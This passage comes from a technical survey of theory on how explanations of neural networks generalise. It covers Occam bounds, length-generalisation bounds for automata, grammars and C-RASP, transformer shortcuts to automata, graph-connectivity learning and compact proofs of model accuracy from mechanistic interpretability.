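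Musat also derives an Occam bound in which a network's norm replaces the explanation's length. Here the network is the hypothesis and the correct answers are the target, so a small norm guarantees that the network does the task correctly on new inputs from the same source.

These results describe the best possible network, and Musat notes that they don't account for how training proceeds. Random weights also don't reproduce Solomonoff's preference for short programs. When Musat considered ever larger looped networks with independently drawn weights, either almost none had a small norm or almost none ever produced any output.

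Even a training method that always found the network with the smallest norm might not exclude patches. Musat's theorem is exact only in the limit, so it allows differences that are small compared with K. A 45-bit patch lengthens a million-bit rule by only 0.0045%, so the network with the smallest norm could run the patched rule without contradicting the theorem.

The GCD experiments are evidence against a general preference for short programs. Euclid's algorithm has a shorter description than the rules that Charton's networks followed, and more training data would not have changed that. However, Euclid's algorithm is arguably short only in a language with loops, which ordinary transformers lack within a single pass. Musat's theorem is likewise restricted to looped networks. A researcher therefore cannot expect training to favor the programs that are shortest in an ordinary programming language.

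### Small classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that recent explanations of deep learning rely on a different kind of simplicity from classical theorems such as the Occam bound. These theorems require a small class of candidates, but each candidate can be as complicated as you like. For example, someone could choose 1,024 random lookup tables in advance and number them with 10 bits each. If one of these tables then matched a network on 1,000 random inputs, the bound would limit the table's error to about 1.2%, as it would for a 10-bit formula.

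Recent explanations are instead based on the simplicity of individual functions. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that networks that classify real images well can also fit random labels almost perfectly. Such networks can represent too many functions for the classical theorems to apply. Many researchers have therefore proposed that training produces a simple function out of the many that fit the data, and that simple functions generalise well.

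Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports the last step. Whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and calling it simple doesn't show that it will predict well. They also consider guarantees based on compressing a trained network, which can be informative only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in a code chosen beforehand. That condition is an assumption about the problem.

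This criticism affects the claim that an explanation's shortness makes it hold on inputs from a new source. The 0.7% guarantee for an explanation still holds, because explanations of 1,000 bits form a small class even if the networks they describe do not.

Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee for new sources, but it depends on features instead of length. If the explanation and the network together use only certain features of the input, and these features have the same joint distribution in both sources, then the explanation and the network will disagree equally often in both, however much the other features change. For instance, turning the top-left pixel yellow does not affect a network that ignores that pixel.

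To be of the same kind, new inputs must match the covered inputs in every feature the network uses, even those the explanation doesn't mention. A network with a dormant circuit may respond to a feature that never varied on the covered inputs, so a researcher can't tell from its outputs on those inputs whether this condition holds. The researcher has to look inside the network or vary the feature.

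Aaronson and colleagues prefer rules that use few features, so they have a reason to reject "grue", which depends on the date as well as the stone. But this preference doesn't exclude a patch that makes addition stop at 1,000. A sum already depends on every digit of both numbers, so the patched rule uses no additional features.

### The assumption that divides the two sides

Both sides accept the theorems but disagree about whether the process that produces the network, or the one that produces the new inputs, favours short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss some ways to defend the assumption that one of them does. One is to claim that the world is simple, which they consider too strong to explain much. Another is to claim that people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find, which is truer in some fields than in others.

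Researchers can test the assumption for networks by training many of them and counting which rules they follow, as with Li and colleagues' 270 bracket classifiers. If the extra condition in the nesting rule takes only ten symbols, or 50 bits, Solomonoff's weights favour the counting rule by about 10¹⁵ to 1. Yet only 66 of the networks followed the counting rule perfectly. The nesting rule might be shorter in some language better suited to two-layer networks, but to predict anything from length, a researcher would have to know that language before training the networks.

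The assumption about new inputs is easy to overlook, but a network's behaviour may well change right where the tested inputs end, because the tokenizer and the training data shape what the network learns and also influence which inputs are convenient to test. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes at 100, just beyond the range that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested, and the tokenizer of Llama 3 8B set the limit of 1,000 in Nikankin and colleagues' tests.

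## When agreement on short inputs settles longer ones

If a researcher knows an upper limit on the complexity of a network's behaviour, agreement on short inputs can prove agreement on inputs of every length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, work out how long the tested inputs must be for several classes of rules. They study a learner that sees strings of 0s and 1s with their correct labels and must find the rule behind the labels. As with the Occam bound, we can treat the labels as a network's outputs and the rule as its explanation.

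### Two automata that agree on 262,143 strings

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. It accepts the string if it finishes in one of the states designated as accepting. The state is its only memory, so an automaton with ten states can distinguish at most ten situations, however long the string is.

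Two automata each have states numbered 0 to 9. Both start in state 0, move up one state with every symbol, whether it is a 0 or a 1, and accept only in state 9. They differ only in the move from state 9, where the ten-cycle automaton returns to state 0 and the nine-cycle automaton returns to state 1.

| Length of the string | Ten-cycle automaton | Nine-cycle automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Rejects | Rejects |
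| 9 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10 to 17 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 18 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 19 | Accepts | Rejects |

The ten-cycle automaton accepts strings of length 9, 19, 29 and so on, and the nine-cycle automaton accepts strings of length 9, 18, 27 and so on. They agree on all 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 strings of up to 17 symbols and disagree on every string of 18 symbols.

Both automata have the same description length, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Each has ten states, and each state needs two entries for the next state, at log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits each, and one bit for whether it is accepting, for a total of about 76 bits. No automaton with fewer states fits the 262,143 strings. An automaton that accepts strings of nine symbols but none shorter has to pass through ten different states while reading one. If it visited a state twice, removing the symbols between the two visits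 would give a shorter string that it also accepts.

A single string of 18 symbols is enough to tell the two automata apart. Two other ten-state automata also fit all the shorter strings. Both return from state 9 to state 0 after one symbol and to state 1 after the other. The strings of 18 symbols rule these out as well, so only one automaton with ten or fewer states still fits.

### Why 2c − 2 symbols are enough

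Chen and colleagues define the length complexity of a class of rules as the smallest N such that any two different rules in the class disagree on some string of at most N symbols. For automata with at most c states, they prove that N is at most 2c − 2. With ten states the bound is 18, the length at which the two automata above first differ.

The proof shows how a learner can reconstruct the smallest automaton for the target rule from strings of this length:

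1. The learner needs at most c − 1 symbols to bring the automaton into any given state, because a longer route would visit some state twice.
2. One more symbol moves the automaton to its next state.
3. At most c − 2 further symbols identify that next state.

The last step needs at most c − 2 symbols. To show this, we can sort the states into two groups, accepting and non-accepting. We then split any group whose members give different answers after one symbol, then after two, and so on. Each extra symbol splits at least one group until every state is on its own, because if one extra symbol splits no group, longer strings won't split any either. Going from two groups to c therefore takes at most c − 2 symbols.

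In the example, nine symbols lead to state 9, and the tenth leads to state 0 or state 1. We can tell which by adding eight more symbols, because the automaton accepts after eight symbols from state 1 but only after nine from state 0.

Chen and colleagues analyse the minimum-complexity interpolator, a learner that returns the least complex rule that fits all the data. If complexity means program length, that rule is the shortest program that fits. They prove that no other learner can guarantee success with shorter strings, because if two rules of complexity at most c agree on every string in the data, any learner will be wrong about one of them. Once the strings reach the length complexity, every other rule that is no more complex than the target gets at least one string wrong, so the interpolator returns the target.

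This conclusion is certain and covers inputs of every length, whereas the Occam bound only limits how often an explanation fails on inputs from the same source. The certainty depends on knowing c. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that a learner that tries rules in a fixed order will eventually settle on the right one, as long as a program can list all the rules. But the learner may never be able to tell when it has done so, because even if the target is just a finite list of accepted strings, a longer string could always turn out to be on the list. If c is known, the learner can give its final answer once it has seen every string of up to 2c − 2 symbols.

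The theorem also explains why patches take many bits to describe in automata. In the 32-symbol language used for the prime formula, a rule change at size 1,000 took only 45 bits. An automaton needs states to keep count if it is to change its behaviour after 1,000 symbols. If two automata with at most 501 states each differ on any string, they differ on one of up to 1,000 symbols. An automaton that matches the ten-cycle automaton up to that length and differs later therefore needs at least 502 states, or about 9,500 bits. The shortest description therefore excludes late changes here, unlike in a general programming language.

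### No computable bound for context-free grammars

A context-free grammar generates strings by replacing symbols. For example, the rule "replace S with 0S1 or with nothing" generates the empty string, 01, 0011, 000111 and so on. Such grammars can describe nesting of any depth, which a finite automaton cannot do.

Only finitely many grammars have complexity at most c, so inputs up to some finite length are enough to tell them all apart. But Chen and colleagues prove that no program can calculate this length, or even an upper bound on it, from c.

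If a program could calculate such a bound, we could decide whether any two grammars generate the same strings. We would calculate the bound from the complexity of the more complex grammar, then test both grammars on every string up to that length. The grammars would be equivalent if they agreed on every string tested, and different otherwise. But no program can decide equivalence for every pair of grammars, so no program can calculate the bound. The proof works even for linear grammars, in which each replacement contains at most one symbol that can itself be replaced, as in the rule for S.

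Conversely, if a program can decide whether two rules are equivalent, it can go through all pairs up to complexity c, find the shortest string on which each non-equivalent pair disagrees, and return the length of the longest of these strings. A computable bound therefore exists exactly when equivalence is decidable.

The 32-symbol language can express a test for any context-free grammar, so it has no computable bound either. A researcher might know that some program of at most 1,000 bits describes a network on all inputs and still have no general method for working out when they have tested enough inputs.

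### Counting programs and transformers

Chen and colleagues also study C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count how many positions so far have some property, add and subtract these counts, and compare the results. C-RASP can express everything that transformers with finite precision can compute, and transformers with unlimited precision can compute everything that C-RASP can express.

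Their one-layer class contains the rules that accept a string when

a·s − b·n − d > 0,

where s is the number of 1s, n is the length of the string, and a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, with a positive. The rule that Gao and colleagues found in their list-closing circuit has this form if we write a 1 for each opening bracket and a 0 for every other token. A threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a = 100, b = 9 and d = 0. For this class, the length that settles the rule grows at most in proportion to T².

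In the two-layer class, each of K heads checks at every position whether the share of 1s so far is above its own threshold. The program then counts the positions where each head's condition held, takes a weighted sum of these counts, and compares it with a multiple of the string's length. The bound for this class is T raised to a power proportional to K.

To prove this, Chen and colleagues draw each string as a path showing how the number of 1s grows along the string. Each head's threshold is a straight line through the origin, and the output depends only on the fraction of the path above each line. If two programs disagree on some string, the set of fractions on which they disagree cannot be extremely thin, because the programs' numbers have limited precision. Some reasonably short string must therefore also produce fractions in that set.

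Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that without these restrictions, no computable bound exists for C-RASP, even with only two layers. They also found a more limited version, positive C-RASP, that can express exactly what fixed-precision transformers can compute. Its bound is computable but exponential, and they proved that no better one is possible.

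| Class of rules | Measure of complexity | Length of strings that settles the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | c states | At most 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | Size of the grammar | No computable bound |
| One-layer class of Chen and colleagues | Numbers up to T | At most proportional to T² |
| Two-layer class of Chen and colleagues | Numbers up to T, K heads | At most T to a power proportional to K |
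| All of C-RASP | Size of the program | No computable bound |
| Positive C-RASP | Size of the program | Exponential |

Exponential bounds seem to conflict with experience, since transformers often handle longer inputs well after training on fairly short examples. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes strong generalisation to longer inputs as well established for the rules that fixed-precision transformers can express. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A long string may have a short description, such as "01 repeated 1,000 times", and the bound becomes polynomial if we measure strings by their compressed length. However, the number of examples needed for a guarantee is still exponential in the size of the smallest program for the task.

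### Assumptions that trained networks need not satisfy

The theorems assume that the learner sees every string up to the required length. For ten states, this means 524,287 strings, which a computer can check quickly. For fifty states, the required length is 98 symbols, which means about 6 × 10²⁹ strings. A random sample would not give the same guarantee, because it might miss the few strings that separate two rules.

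Chen and colleagues also assume a learner that always finds the least complex rule. They acknowledge that this is computationally intractable in general, and that they chose this learner because gradient descent is hard to analyse. The GCD networks and the bracket classifiers showed that ordinary training does not reliably find the shortest rule.

A researcher who explains a network after training does not need this second assumption. Suppose the network's behaviour and the explanation both correspond to automata with at most c states. If they agree on every string of up to 2c − 2 symbols, the explanation is faithful at every length, however the network came to behave as it does. The researcher can count the explanation's states, but also needs a limit for the network. A recurrent network such as an LSTM, which updates a stored list of numbers with each symbol, always has one. If it stores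 32 numbers at 16 bits each, it can be in at most 2⁵¹² different states. But the researcher would then need agreement on strings of up to about 2⁵¹³ symbols. To get a useful limit, the researcher has to show that the network uses far fewer states than it could.

### Shortcuts to automata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a network can match a small automaton on familiar strings without working like one, and how this can go wrong. A recurrent network can follow an automaton step by step, but a transformer with a few layers cannot take a hundred steps in sequence. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the input has symbols.

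Shortcuts can be exact. Each symbol defines a function from the automaton's current state to its next state. A transformer can combine these functions in neighbouring pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 100 symbols need about seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut of this kind, and that many have shallower ones.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" describes small transformers, similar to GPT-2, trained on 19 automata with random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings from the same source. Memorisation cannot explain this, because training used at most a million strings and there are at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones.

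The networks did much worse on strings unlike those in training. One task was parity, which means determining whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In training, 0s and 1s were equally common. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and it dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Shifting the position numbers randomly during training raised accuracy on longer strings, but not to 100%.

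Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers count the 1s and then look up whether that count is odd, although they did not trace the computation in full. The networks failed on counts that were rare in training, which supports this suggestion. When 0s and 1s are equally likely, only about one in 62,000 strings of 100 symbols has more than 70 1s. When each symbol has an 80% chance of being a 1, nearly every string has that many. A network that had learned a table of counts would therefore have had very little training on the entries it needs for these strings.

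The parity automaton has two states, so 2c − 2 is 2. If a researcher knew that a network's behaviour needed at most two states, checking the seven strings of up to two symbols would show whether it computes parity. But a table of counts that becomes unreliable at high values needs many more states, so the short explanation gives the wrong value for c. Agreement on strings fifty times as long as the theorem requires for two states therefore did not show that the network computes parity.

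Recurrent networks kept perfect accuracy under both changes. So did transformers that wrote out the intermediate states and gave more attention to recent symbols, which led them to update the state one step at a time. Neural networks can therefore do the task, and the failures reflect how the other networks solved it.

### Graph connectivity and the limits of two layers

Later work has shown more precisely when a transformer learns an algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) study a task on graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The network must decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes.

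A general algorithm can use the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for every node paired with itself. The entry for two nodes in Aᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k steps connects them. In a simplified transformer, each layer multiplies three copies of its current matrix together, so it can triple the distance covered. Ye and colleagues prove that L layers can handle every graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, is at most 3ᴸ. They also prove that any such network with non-negative weights fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. In their experiments, trained networks were reliable only up to distance 9 with two layers and 27 with three, even though their weights were not constrained to be non-negative.

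But a network that can represent the algorithm may not learn it. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, and the networks were almost perfect on new random graphs. The researchers then tested them on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, and on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques, in which every node shares an edge with every other node in its clique. The share of graphs on which the networks got every pair right fell to nearly zero, although connected nodes in these graphs are never more than nine steps apart.

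The analysis of the simplified transformer suggests why. Under some symmetry assumptions, its weights split into two parts. One part combines information only between neighbouring nodes and carries out the matrix algorithm. The other predicts that two nodes are connected if both have a high degree (many edges), whether or not a path joins them. This heuristic works fairly well on random graphs, but it wrongly connects the two cliques because every node in them has nine edges.

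The training graphs determine whether the model relies on the algorithm or the heuristic. If two nodes are connected but too far apart for the algorithm, only the heuristic can give the right answer, so training strengthens it. In disconnected graphs, the heuristic predicts connections that don't exist, so training weakens it. Ye and colleagues therefore removed all graphs with a diameter above 3ᴸ from the training data. The simplified transformers then relied almost entirely on the algorithm, and ordinary two-layer transformers generalised to the chains and cliques. Keeping a small share of graphs above the limit did no harm, but removing too many graphs did. One-layer networks trained without any graphs whose diameter equalled their limit failed on longer chains.

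Getting more examples of the full task right would not have helped here, since the hardest examples taught the heuristic. Even the successful two-layer networks should fail to connect the two ends of a chain of eleven nodes, which are ten steps apart. "There is a path" and "there is a path of at most nine steps" describe the networks' behavior equally well on every graph of diameter nine or less, but the analysis of the layers gives a reason to choose the second.

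### Proofs that use the mechanism

Researchers can also use a mechanistic explanation to prove how accurate a particular trained network is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the Max-of-K task, in which a network receives K numbers and must return the largest. Their main experiments used K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

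The head gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 20, 20, 20, 21, the number 21 therefore gets about 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 20s together.

The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of the network, but it quickly becomes impractical for larger K. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the network to shorten the proof.

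Their first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average. They prove that if a mixture of smaller numbers causes an error, some single number from the mixture would cause one too. For the input 5, 12, 40, 30, they therefore only need to check sequences that contain the largest number, 40, the last number, 30, and at most one other value from the input. This makes the number of cases on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The reduction would be much larger with ten numbers, which allow about 10¹⁸ possible inputs but still only three values to vary at a time.

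Even shorter proofs use the attention pattern. A number five below the maximum gets only about 1/480 as much attention as the maximum, so it hardly matters which small number it is. The proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the most harmful one. This loses some precision, because different numbers may be most harmful to different parts of the calculation.

Knowledge of the network can reduce this loss. Suppose, for example, that we want the minimum of y + (z − y), where y is 0 or 10 and z is between −1 and 1. The true minimum is −1. If we minimise the two terms separately, we get 0 and −11, which sum to −11, because we let y be 0 in one term and 10 in the other. If we know that the second term depends mostly on y, we can split it into its average over z, which is −y, and a small remainder, z. We add the average to the first term before minimising, and get 0 −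 1 = −1. Gross and colleagues use the same trick for parts of the network that barely vary with one of their inputs.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check at most three different values at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers together, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Treat small numbers together, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

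Checking three values at a time makes the proof about four million times shorter and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further gains only another factor of 16 and weakens the guarantee much more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this trade-off as a way to grade explanations, judging accuracy by how tight the guarantee is and simplicity by how short the proof is. A better explanation allows a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length, as the averaging trick does.

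Gross and colleagues prove that each calculation gives a valid lower limit for any network of this type, whether or not the network works as they think. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case, so a wrong explanation makes the guarantee weak, possibly close to 0%, but still true. They also compared networks whose attention depended almost purely on the size of the numbers with others that fitted this description less well. For proofs of the same length, a closer fit tended to give a better guarantee.

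Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem when small errors pass through several parts of a network. Simplifying the attention calculation as a whole causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each of its matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel in practice.

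Later studies applied the method to other small networks, including those that add modulo a number. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to settle a dispute between two earlier studies, which had described different algorithms in the same networks. These networks combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. The paper turned both interpretations and its own into proofs of accuracy, and concluded that the earlier accounts did not fully explain the networks' behaviour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle for larger models is that people must write each proof by hand. It explores whether a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, could help, but leaves constructing a formal proof to future work.

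### Which inputs a proof covers

The guarantee for Max-of-K is for average accuracy over all sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, with each sequence equally likely. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on almost 790,000 sequences, and these errors could all be of one kind, as with the Occam bound. In these networks, copying is least reliable for numbers below about 7. About one in 7,000 sequences (2,401 in total) consists entirely of such numbers, so a network could get every one of them wrong and still reach 99.98% accuracy.

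If small numbers matter more in practice, a researcher can repeat the proof with a distribution that makes them common, or check every small input separately.

The proof also does not cover sequences of five numbers, although "attend to the largest and copy it" sounds as if it would work for any length. The network has learned parameters for only four positions. Gross and colleagues trained other networks for other sequence lengths and calculated a new guarantee for each.
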